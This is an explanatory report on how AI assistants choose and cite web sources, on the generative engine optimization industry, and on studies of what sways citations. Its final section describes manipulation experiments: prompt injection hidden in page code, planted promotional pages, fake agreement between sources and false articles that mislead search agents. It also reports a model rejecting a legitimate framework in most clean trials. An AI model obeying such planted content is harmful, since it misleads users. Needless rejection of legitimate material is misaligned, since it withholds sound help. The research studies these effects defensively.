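# How AI assistants should weigh commercially optimized content when choosing sources

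## How assistants find sources and why companies write for them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in prose, and they can search the web and link to pages that support the answer. A person who asks for advice on a purchase gets a few paragraphs and a handful of links instead of a search engine's ranked list. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) distinguishes answers inside Google's results page, as AI Overviews and AI Mode, from those in standalone assistants that users visit directly. Many companies now write and edit pages to get their pages and brands into these answers. How an assistant should treat those pages depends on how it finds and selects the sources it cites.

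### From a question to a citation

An assistant asked "What is the best office chair for back pain?" may search the web or answer from what its model learned in training, in which case it usually cites nothing. Assistants differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The operator's instructions explain part of such gaps. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's count. Topic also matters. ChatGPT searches more often for travel questions than for health questions, and the chair question is partly about health.

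Sellers seem to have no way to influence the answers to some questions. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which researchers ran each of sixteen prompts ten times through a ChatGPT model with web search available. Four of the prompts never produced a citation, though the model may still have searched and used pages without citing them.

If the assistant does search, it first rewrites the question. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it answers. They put 80 questions to GPT-5.5 Instant, twenty times each. The model averaged 1.45 search queries per answer and never used the user's exact wording. On a smaller set of questions, a slower setting, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged almost twelve queries over about three rounds, and the later rounds were more specific. The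 office-chair question might therefore become "ergonomic office chair lumbar support review", and a page would have to match that query to be found.

The rewritten query can also favour a brand before the assistant retrieves any pages. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations. In 21 of them, the first query named a brand that the user had not typed. Brands named in the queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is tiny, and a famous or good brand would tend to appear in both the queries and the answer anyway. Still, a brand that the model learned about in training probably has an advantage.

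Next comes retrieval, the step in which the search tool returns candidate pages. A page must be open to it: Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible for a text preview, and OpenAI requires that the site not block its search crawler. What comes back then varies by product. Amani and colleagues also analyzed conversations that 613 users had donated, and the averages look like this:

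| Assistant | Search queries per prompt | Pages retrieved per prompt | Share of retrieved pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.80 | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.55 | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 14.4 | 34.1% |

The search tools behind these products also tend to return different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results that ChatGPT and Grok receive, but Amani and colleagues found neither site in Claude's results. A forum thread praising a chair could therefore reach many ChatGPT users and no Claude users.

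Assistants usually sort the pages they retrieve again before reading them. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. A fast method, such as matching keywords, first picks out a manageable set of pages. A reranker, a model that compares the pages with the query more carefully, then puts them in order, and only the top few enter the context, the text available to the assistant when it writes. If the context holds ten pages, the eleventh contributes nothing, but a small increase in its score can bring it in and push another page out. Commercial operators disclose little about this stage, so the design is a plausible reconstruction.

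The model then reads the context, writes its answer and attaches links. Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant. The cited pages include some supporting pages that the user does not see listed separately. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), 80% of responses from the AI search engines examined contained fewer than ten distinct web addresses.

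A page can influence an answer without being cited. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and checked each against the cited and retrieved pages. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. A manufacturer's page may therefore supply the sentence about lumbar support while the paragraph's link points to a magazine.

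### The arithmetic of a citation

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, condenses these steps into one identity:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search happens) × Pr(retrieved, given a search) × Pr(cited, given retrieval)

This follows from the basic rules of probability and holds exactly if an assistant cites only pages it has retrieved. Assistants come close to meeting that condition. Amani and colleagues found that at most about 5% of cited addresses came from outside the search results.

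If the factors for a chair maker's page are 0.42, 0.10 and 0.30, their product is 0.0126, so about 1.3% of answers to the question cite the page. If the company pays for a rewrite that triples the last factor to 0.90, the share rises to 3.8%. Even if the assistant cited the page every time it retrieved it, the share would be only 4.2%. Tripling the retrieval probability to 0.30 instead would also give 3.8%, but that factor has much more room to rise. At a retrieval probability of 0.60, with the last factor still at 0.30, the share would reach 7.6%.

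Only the first of these numbers comes from data; the 0.10 and the 0.30 are made up for the example. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put Swiss consumer questions to four AI search products up to ten times each, and 42.2% of the ChatGPT runs returned at least one citation. Martinez treats that as the share of runs in which ChatGPT searched. It is more likely a lower bound, because an assistant can search and then cite nothing, and the rate for shopping questions alone may well differ. Measured values for the last factor range from a few percent to about a third, depending on the product and on what the researchers count as a retrieved page.

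Under this identity, dropping all answers without citations, a common error in marketing reports, would put the chair maker's share at 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%, more than twice the true figure. Another error is to average each factor over many different questions and then multiply the averages. The result is too low if a page is easiest to retrieve for the same questions that trigger a search.

These are probabilities because the same question gets different sources from one run to the next. Schulte and colleagues repeated prompts within 24 hours and divided the number of sources cited both times by the number cited at least once. The average was between 0.32 and 0.43 depending on the product category, and 0.23 for ChatGPT alone. Retrieval also varies. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 44.5% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a given question appeared in only one of twenty runs. A chair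 maker therefore learns very little from asking the question once and finding its page missing.

### From search engine optimization to generative engine optimization

Companies have long competed for places in search results. Search engine optimization (SEO) means improving signals such as a page's keywords, links and content quality so that the page ranks higher. SEO practitioners and their customers can both look up a page's rank.

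Once search engines began writing answers, companies had a reason to compete for a place in them. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, and Google presented its Search Generative Experience that May. In November 2023, Pranjal Aggarwal of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and five co-authors, three of them at Princeton, posted the paper that named the new practice generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO means shaping content so that AI assistants retrieve it, cite it or name the brand behind it. Some vendors call it answer engine optimization. The paper's best-known result is that rewriting a page could raise its share of the answer by up to about 40%. But the researchers had already given the model the page, along with four others, so they tested only the last stage of the process, in which the model writes an answer from its sources. Martinez notes that marketers often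 present the figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, which the experiment did not test.

People disagree about how new GEO is. Google says in its guide for site owners that optimizing for its AI features is still SEO. That is a fair description of Google's own products, because those features draw on its ordinary ranking systems, but it fits ChatGPT less well. For the 80 questions in Jiang and colleagues' study, five pages of Google results contained only 6.4% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited, and 22.8% of the websites. A company that ranks well on Google therefore has some advantage in ChatGPT but cannot rely on it.

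An industry sells help with this. Wen and colleagues studied the websites and technical blogs of four GEO firms and found a similar routine at each. The firm uses a language model to generate many variants of the questions customers might ask, then writes content to match them. It places that content on the client's site and on outside platforms that assistants often cite, and queries the assistants repeatedly to see what changed. A chair maker might buy a rewritten product page, posts on forums and review sites, and a regular report on how often ChatGPT mentions its chairs compared with a rival's. The forum posts can amount to spam, as Koebler (2026) reported of peptide sellers in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

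Investors have noticed tracking most. Profound, a New York company founded in 2024, shows brands how often assistants mention them and in what context. It raised $180 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.8 billion, nearly double its February valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Profound raised $180m at a $1.8bn valuation*). Its smaller competitor Peec AI was reportedly raising money in June at a valuation of $200 million, twice what it had been eight months before (Dina, 2026, *Peec AI doubles its valuation to $200M on GEO bet*). The software company HubSpot sells a tracking tool for $50 a month. All this is still small beside the SEO market, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put at more than $80 billion in 2025.

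Valuations reflect what investors expect, but there is little evidence that the services work. None of the 45 studies Martinez reviewed showed a technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants find a page at all or on what users do afterwards.

The demand is easier to document. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 poll in which 60% of 1,437 American adults said they used AI to find information at least some of the time, and a survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries in which 39% used it for product discovery and related tasks. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) has the most recent sales figures. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to American retail sites through links from AI services were up 91% from the year before. Those visits were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, compared with 17% more likely a year earlier.

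Adobe sells GEO software, so it has a stake in the trend, but its data cover over a trillion visits to retail sites and are hard to match elsewhere. The higher purchase rate does not show that the assistant persuaded anyone, because someone who clicks through from an assistant has often compared the options already and is close to buying. The reason hardly matters to the chair maker, since each of these visits brought in about twice the revenue of an ordinary one.

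### What the seller wants and what the user wants

Wen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a similar question about office chairs. The user wants neutral advice, and the company that runs the assistant wants a helpful answer. A retailer, which they call ErgoChair, wants visibility and sales and hires a GEO firm to get them. These interests partly overlap. ErgoChair knows its own seat depths, prices and warranty terms better than any reviewer does, and a page that states them clearly helps both the assistant and the buyer. The interests conflict when a different chair, a cheap cushion or a visit to a physiotherapist would serve the user better, because ErgoChair gains from the citation either way.

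The assistant has to choose among candidate pages out of the user's sight. A search engine's results page also reflects a choice, but the user can scroll down it, notice which entries are labeled "sponsored" and open the ninth link instead of the first. An assistant's answer shows only the pages the assistant selected. On average, GPT-5.5 Instant leaves out about 17 of roughly 23 candidate pages.

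One reply is that citations already solve this, since a reader can follow the links and judge the sources, much as with ordinary search. Wen and colleagues consider that view and reject it, I think rightly

An assistant's citations link only to the pages it selected. Readers can check whether a cited review supports what the assistant took from it, but they can't see why the assistant chose a retailer's guide to back pain over a hospital's. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) compared the pages that models visited with the pages they cited, and found that the search logs may be incomplete. OpenAI in particular seems to return only a subset of the relevant pages its models visited. Even researchers may therefore have no record of whether the assistant considered the hospital's guide.

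## What makes an assistant cite one page over another

Outsiders can't watch an assistant choose its sources, but they can edit a page and see whether the assistant's choice changes. Researchers have done this since 2023, mostly with edits meant to keep the page accurate. In the first experiments, rewriting a page seemed to greatly improve its chances of being cited. When later experiments added competing pages that were also optimized and a search step that could miss the page, most of the gains shrank or turned into losses.

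### Rewriting a page the model already has

In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer a question with citations, using the text of Google's top five results. They then picked one of the five pages at random, used a language model to rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

The researchers scored each page by its share of the answer. The words in a sentence count towards the page it cites. Early sentences count for more because the researchers multiplied each sentence's word count by e^(−p/n), where p is the sentence's position and n sets how quickly the weight falls. The five pages' scores add up to 100, so the average is 20. The pages they picked averaged 19.3 before any editing.

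Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, the best result. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, making the prose smoother to 24.7, and citing outside sources to 24.6. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7.

Most of the successful edits add material. Smoothing the prose comes closest to showing a pure presentation effect, which is the change in a page's citation rate when its wording or layout changes but its facts stay the same. The added material was not always sound. One published example inserts "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots at work, with no source for the figure. Martinez notes that the set-up did not strongly require such additions to be true.

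The familiar "up to 40%" comes from the increase from 19.3 to 27.2, which is 41%. It doesn't measure how often an assistant finds the page. Suppose a chair maker's page reaches the assistant's context for 10% of questions. Averaged over all questions, its score is 10% of 19.3, or 1.93. If the rewrite doesn't change how often the page is retrieved, the score rises to 2.72. If the new wording matches searches less well and retrieval drops to 7%, the score is 1.90, slightly lower than before the company paid for the rewrite.

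A follow-up test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, has the same limit. Quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1, but the test covered only 200 examples, and the researchers uploaded the texts as files.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried optimizing all five pages at once. Adding references to every page raised the score of the page Google had ranked fifth by 115% and lowered the top-ranked page's score by 30%. They saw this as good news for small websites, which rarely rank first. But each percentage is relative to the page's own starting score, and the fifth-ranked page may have started with a low one. The scores also add up to a fixed total, so a page can gain only if others lose. The test did not measure whether readers got better answers.

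### Rivals that optimize too

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same rewrites on about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. In three subject areas (retail goods, video games and books), the questions asked for product recommendations. In the other three, they asked for answers drawn from web pages, news reports and debate material. The researchers added two methods. One combined the other edits, and the other put a short summary at the top of the page to guide the model. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited the page after the edit.

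With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement. (The paper's text gives 54, but its results table lists ten methods, which would make 60 combinations.) The summary helped in retail and video games, and the combined edit helped in retail. No method helped with question answering, and none helped in any subject area with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

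The summary gave the best result, but it moved retail pages up by only 0.36 places on average. Of those pages, 61% stayed where they were, 26% rose and 13% fell. Moving an unedited page to the top of the model's context raised it by 2.77 places.

Puerto and colleagues point to the measure as the reason the earlier gains mostly vanished, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any sooner. They add that the position-weighted scores from 2023 already showed this, but that is hard to see in the 2023 table, where quotations raise the weighted score from 19.3 to 27.2 and the unweighted score by almost the same amount, from 19.5 to 27.8. The newer models and different subjects may well matter too.

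The average gain per adopter also fell steadily towards zero as Puerto and colleagues increased the number of pages using the method from one in ten to all ten. This was almost unavoidable with their measure, because a page can move up the order only if another moves down. A chair maker that optimizes early might gain a little, then lose it when its competitors hire the same optimization firm.

### Putting the search step back

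Neither of these experiments tested whether a rewritten page would still be retrieved. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most GEO research still fixes the set of pages in advance. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added retrieval and reranking. They built a search engine over 171,003 web pages and ran 2,700 questions through it. For each question, keyword matching selected 100 passages, a reranker chose the best ten, and GPT-5-mini wrote an answer from those.

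The researchers then took one of the pages that had reached the model, rewrote it without reference to the question, put it back in the collection and ran the question again. These are the average effects of ten rewriting methods that changed only the body text:

| Where the page appears | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 20 search results | 58% | 53% | −9% |
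| In the top 10 after reranking | 100% | 84% | −16% |
| Among the answer's citations | 50% | 47% | −6% |

Some rewrites replaced plain words with grander ones, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating", so a search for the plain word no longer matched. The worst method was AutoGEO, a set of rules that earlier researchers had derived from the preferences of AI search engines. It cut the citation rate from 50% to 39%.

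Dividing the last row by the one above it helps reconcile these losses with the gains of 2023. Before the rewrite, the model cited 50 of every 100 of these pages that it read. Afterwards it cited 47 of 84, or 56%. It read fewer of the pages after they were rewritten, but cited a somewhat larger share of those it read. The rewrite may not explain all of that increase, because the pages that stay in the top ten despite a rewrite are probably the more relevant ones.

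The design is also biased towards finding losses. Every page in the sample started in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out of the context but could not lift one in from eleventh place.

Changing only the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels did better. When Kim and colleagues tried this, the page's presence in the top 20 rose by 22% and its citation rate by 2%. One vague title, "Panel Clarifies Advice", became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance", which helps a person scanning the results as much as it helps the search engine. A method the researchers designed for all the stages together raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%.

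Shopping was the only subject where every existing method lowered the citation rate. Kim and colleagues suggest that product pages are already well organized, and that the edits move them away from the casual tone of shopping questions. Editing body text still caused losses with a search method that compares meanings instead of words, but they were smaller, with presence in the top 20 falling by only 2%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the losses were larger, and the citation rate fell from 77% to 68%.

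### Pages that differ in one respect

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested one difference between pages at a time, whereas a rewrite changes many things at once. The researchers took 100 product reviews, replaced the brands and publishers with invented names, and made pairs of pages that differed in only one of 18 respects. They then gave a model a question with one pair as its only search results and recorded which page it cited first. Except when testing the effect of order, they swapped the two pages to cancel out any preference for whichever was listed first.

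The experiment ran 42,000 trials on each of six models, 252,000 in all: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and three from the GPT-5 family. The table gives the odds that a model cites the first kind of page before the second. Odds of 4 mean it does so 80% of the time, and odds of 1 mean it has no preference.

| Difference between the two pages | Lowest odds among the six models | Highest odds |
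|---|---|---|
| On topic or off topic | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Listed first or second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | 14.4 | over 10,000 |
| Price given or missing | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Specifications given or missing | 8.6 | over 10,000 |
| Confident or hedged wording | 2.7 | 754 |
| Dated 2026 or undated | 1.2 | 13.0 |
| Clear sections or dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Relevance and position matter most in all six models, and layout hardly matters. Prices and recent dates also help in every model, though less uniformly than Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest. They write that the odds for both are above 100 in every model, but in their table the odds for prices are between 6 and 36 in four models, and the odds for dates are below 100 in two.

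For GPT-5 Mini, a page from 2026 beats an undated page by 3.5 to 1, and an undated page beats one from 2019 by about 1.6 to 1. Multiplying these gives odds of a little over 5 to 1 for 2026 against 2019, whereas the measured odds are 1,494 to 1. Estimates this large are imprecise, but the gap suggests that dates affect the model's choice strongly when both pages have one and only weakly when just one does.

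The huge odds partly reflect the experiment's design. If two reviews are identical except for their order, even a slight preference for the first can decide nearly every trial. Real searches usually return more than two results, which differ in many ways at once. About 86% of the answers linked to only one address, so the losing page usually got no citation. All three researchers work at Sprinklr, a software company that has piloted the checklist they drew from these results.

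Much of this advice is harmless for a company with an accurate page. Stating a chair's price and specifications, for example, also helps the buyer. The preference for confident wording is more concerning because it gives writers a reason to delete honest caveats.

### Comparing pages of the same website

These experiments used fixed collections or invented pairs of pages. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied models searching the live web. Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, they asked three small models the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar. They used the companies' APIs, so the systems the paper calls ChatGPT and Gemini may behave differently from the apps with those names.

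The collection contains 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most answers are about home internet service in the United States, a market with a few large brands. The rest are about proposal-writing software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market of small vendors.

The obvious way to find out whether a feature helps is to compare pages that have it with pages that don't. But assistants may cite a page often because its website is popular, whatever is on the page. Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with others on the same website. For the home internet data, their model was

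log₂(1 + citations) = level of the website + effects of the page's features + remainder

The model's first term accounts for everything that a website's pages have in common, such as the site's fame. The model was fitted to 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites, with fourteen features per page, and a feature's effect counted as real only if it passed five statistical checks.

FAQ blocks, the lists of frequently asked questions that GEO firms often recommend, show why this matters. Across all websites, pages with an FAQ block received 18.1% more citations. Within websites they received 3.4% fewer, a difference small enough to be chance. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses inside every group. The websites that assistants cite most also use FAQ blocks most. In the top quarter of websites by citations, 43% of pages have one, compared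 with 23% in the bottom quarter. The example below uses those two shares with invented citation counts:

| Website | Pages with an FAQ block | Citations per page with one | Pages without | Citations per page without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 43 | 39 | 57 | 40 |
| Obscure | 23 | 14 | 77 | 15 |
| Both together | 66 | 30.3 | 134 | 25.6 |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block do slightly worse than pages without one. In the combined row they do 18% better, but only because more of them belong to the popular site. A consultant who looked only at the combined row would recommend FAQ blocks to everyone.

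Summary boxes, author details, structured data (machine-readable labels) and faster loading are also commonly recommended. In comparisons between websites, each was associated with 7.5% to 20.9% more citations, but none had a significant effect within a single website.

Pages that matched the questions better still received more citations. A page whose best paragraph matched them one standard deviation better than average received 15.5% more citations than others on its website. For the title, the figure was 14.1%. The best paragraph was, on average, near the middle of the page. A chair maker would therefore do better to answer "Which chair suits a short person?" in plain words somewhere on the page than to add an "FAQ" box. Even these findings are associations, because pages on the same website still differ in ways that nobody measured.

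Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion from about two million citations in the business-software market. They work at Discovered Labs, which runs a citation-measurement platform. Overlap between a page and the prompts was again the best predictor. When they compared pages on the same website, the effects of the usual checklist were small or absent. For example, an FAQ section on a third-party page was associated with about 5% more citations. The agreement between the two studies is a little weaker as evidence than if they were independent, because Chen and Koudas use nearly the same five checks.

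The two teams disagree about how much the website matters. Moore and Dunne attribute most of the variation in citations to differences between websites, while Chen and Koudas attribute 87% of it to differences between pages of the same website. The samples differ, and Moore and Dunne judge a website's importance partly from the citation counts of its own pages, which makes the website look more important. They call their estimate of the variation between websites an upper bound.

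A descriptive study, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026), points the same way on question-and-answer formats. It scored how strongly each cited page seemed to shape the answer, using signs such as shared phrases and repeated references. Pages in question-and-answer form scored about 6% lower than the others.

### How much retrieval explains

Matching the questions helps, but all fourteen features together account for only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages of one website. Day-to-day chance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Chen and Koudas measured this by counting each page's citations separately on odd and even days, and the two counts agreed closely.

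The researchers sent all 651 home internet questions to the OpenAI and Google models 13 more times, ending on 7 October. OpenAI's interface returns the search queries and a ranked list of the pages found, so the researchers could also see which pages ChatGPT retrieved but did not cite. ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 web addresses it cited were in its search results.

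How often a page appeared in these replayed searches, and how high it ranked, explained 32% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations among pages on the same website, with an uncertainty range of 24% to 42%. In the small-vendor market, search appearance and rank explained 30% and page features explained 10%, but the sample was too small to establish that the two differ.

It is easy to read too much into the 32%, because an assistant that cites only pages it retrieves will necessarily show a strong link between retrieval and citation. What remains is mostly to explain why the search returns a page, and Chen and Koudas can answer only part of that. ChatGPT's search ranks pages more by meaning than by shared keywords, but text match explains little of the order, and the other signals are hidden.

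Once pages are in the list, ChatGPT's own ranking largely determines which ones it cites. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. At equal rank, the odds of a citation were 1.7 times as high for a brand's own page and 0.3 times as high for a Reddit thread. FAQ blocks and structured data were associated with slightly lower odds.

This complicates Puerto and colleagues' advice, based on their experiment, that traditional SEO remains essential. A page's position in the context matters, but Google's ranking does not determine that position for ChatGPT. When Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own search queries on Google, 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. Links from other websites, a classic SEO signal, were associated with more citations mainly for Gemini.

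Pages don't stay highly cited for long either. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week windows and compared the citation counts. Within a single window, about two thirds of the variation between pages of one website was repeatable. For ChatGPT, windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation, and windows ten weeks apart shared only 14%. If a company edits a page and its citations rise the next month, the cause may be drift in the search results rather than the edit.

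### The order of sources and the names of brands

Models usually read top-ranked pages first, so their preference for those pages could come from the reading order rather than the rank. To separate the two, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated each source through all eight positions. GPT-5.4 nano cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when the same source came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, whatever its position.

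These effects are far smaller than in Vishwakarma and colleagues' experiment, where the first of two pages with the same content almost always won. Order seems to matter less when the sources differ in substance, and for some models it may not matter at all. An assistant's operator could shuffle the sources to remove the effect, but the original ranking also carries useful information, since it still predicted citations after the researchers randomized the order.

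A second experiment tested the effect of brand names. The researchers wrote profiles of equal length for real products, added an excerpt about each from another publisher, and asked the models to choose the best three of five. They masked or revealed the names of the brands and publishers while keeping every fact the same. Any model's choices vary a little from run to run, so they compared the effect of a name with the variation between repeated runs.

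Revealing brand names changed GPT-5.4 nano's choices 2.1 times as much as repetition did, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's 3.3 times as much. Revealing publisher names had a much smaller effect, at 1.3 and 1.6 times. With GPT-5.4 nano, the cable company Spectrum reached the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was shown, while Google Fiber did so 12 points more often. A well-known name can therefore make a brand less likely to be chosen, and the model's associations with the brand appear to matter more than its fame.

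In a variant, the instructions stated that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information, but GPT-5.4 nano still put the same profile in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Larger models might follow the instruction better, but Chen and Koudas did not test any.

What a model knows also affects its searches, as the small sample of ChatGPT conversations described earlier suggested. When GPT-5.4 nano named a brand for a question without searching, it also included that brand in its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. For 46% of its mentions of brands the user had not named, no cited page that named the brand supported the mention, so editing a page can do little about these mentions.

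### A company's own pages or third-party coverage

Marketers often conclude that the surest way to get a company into an assistant's answer is through earned media, their term for coverage by third parties. The main evidence comes from *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen et al., 2025), which compares Google's top ten results with the citations of a search-enabled GPT-4o on consumer questions such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". For cars in the United States, 82% of GPT-4o's citations went to independent media and review sites, compared with 45% of Google's results. For consumer electronics, GPT-4o's share was 92%. It almost never cited forums or social media.

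In a 2025 test on well-known brands, 6.5% of ChatGPT's links went to brand websites, compared with 25.1% of Gemini's. The order was reversed in 2026 data on the home internet market, where 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to internet providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties. Moore and Dunne's data also show the newer order, with 39% of ChatGPT's citations and 14% of Gemini's going to pages that the brands control.

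The type of question probably explains part of the change. Ranking the best smartphones requires comparing them, which reviewers do. Many of the home internet questions are about equipment, prices or customer support, for which the provider's own page is often the natural source. Chen and Chen saw a similar shift in 2025, when GPT-4o cited more brand pages for questions about where to buy something. But the models and their search tools had also changed by 2026, and nobody has run the old questions on the new systems to separate the two causes.

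Third-party coverage may matter most for companies the model can't name from memory. In the small-vendor market, the odds that ChatGPT's answer named a vendor were about 40 times as high when a cited third-party page named it. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times as high. The model could often name those providers from memory, but few of the small vendors.

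## How far promotional and false pages sway assistants

Most of the rewrites described so far were meant to keep a page accurate, and they helped it little. Researchers have also tested pages that deserve no citation, such as spam, planted recommendations and fabrications. Some of these had almost no effect, but in one experiment a single false article reduced GPT-5's correct answers by more than half.

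### Content farms and search spam

Assistants can favour poor pages even when nobody is attacking them. In 2025 Anthropic described building Claude's research feature, in which several agents search the web at once. Testers of early versions noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower. Anthropic changed the agents' instructions in response, but didn't report how often the agents had chosen content farms. It is also unclear how much the agents were just following the search tool's ranking.

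Outright spam seems to do worse. For *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam pages, each of which ranked in Google's top 50 results for a particular search term. The pages relied on old tricks, such as stuffing pages with popular keywords or linking networks of worthless sites to one another. The researchers entered those search terms into nine AI search products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and checked whether the answers linked to the spam.

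On average, the products did not search in 15.7% of cases. When they did search, the results lacked the spam page 98.2% of the time. When the results included it, the answer left it out 85.2% of the time. The probability that a spam page reached the answer was therefore 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148, or about 0.2%.

Part of the 98.2% may reflect differences between search tools rather than good filtering. The researchers chose pages that Google ranked, and other search tools, especially ChatGPT's, often return different pages, good or bad. A fairer test of filtering would compare the spam with honest pages from the same Google results. The products tested were also early versions, running models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

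Text aimed at the model swayed assistants more. Chen, Hong and colleagues set up 450 websites and tried seven ways of writing for AI search engines. Two of the seven doubled the baseline rate of successful manipulation.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested such text on Bing, Perplexity and other systems. Some texts gave the model commands, while others only tried to persuade it, and both kinds could make a model promote the attacker's content over competitors'. Text that closely matched the user's question was the most convincing, so a page could be recommended on the basis of a false claim.

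### A false page among the top results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, tested what happens when a false page tops the search results. They built four small artificial webs with thousands of articles, so they knew which claims were true. They wrote questions about these webs and dropped any that a strong model could answer without searching, which left 587. The models could search and read without limit. In half the runs, the researchers added one article with detailed false claims about the question's topic and listed it first in the results of the model's first search.

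| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it | Second figure as a share of the first | Searches and page reads per question, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 28% | 6.45, 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 35% | 3.88, 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 22% | 1.83, 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 14% | 1.14, 1.13 |

The models mostly did not detect that anything was wrong. The average gap between GPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from about 30 to 64 percentage points. People who answered a small sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

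The set-up was harsh in some ways. The researchers tailored each false article to the question's topic, made 43% of the sites unreliable, and gave the models no advice about checking sources. The models in the table are all more than a year old.

Newer models differ widely on a related test. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They gave the models real Google results, but replaced either the first result or the first three with results promoting a particular product or service. An attempt succeeded if the final answer recommended that product or service.

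With six kinds of planted material, each model faced 264 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target, and GPT-5.4-mini did so twice. Grok 4.3 did so in 7.6% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. What the researchers planted mattered about as much as the model:

| Planted material | Average success across the 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
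| Commands hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A promotional search summary attached to a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages linked by citations | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden commands hardly work on these models any more, but fake agreement between sources does sway them. Fake agreement is also harder to recognize, because honest sources agree with each other too.

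If a model is never misled by planted pages, it may just be too suspicious. In a smaller test about add-on skills for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in eight of ten cases where the researchers had planted nothing. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly perfect in the main test, but in this one it and GPT-5.5 accepted invented skills in 17 of 18 cases.

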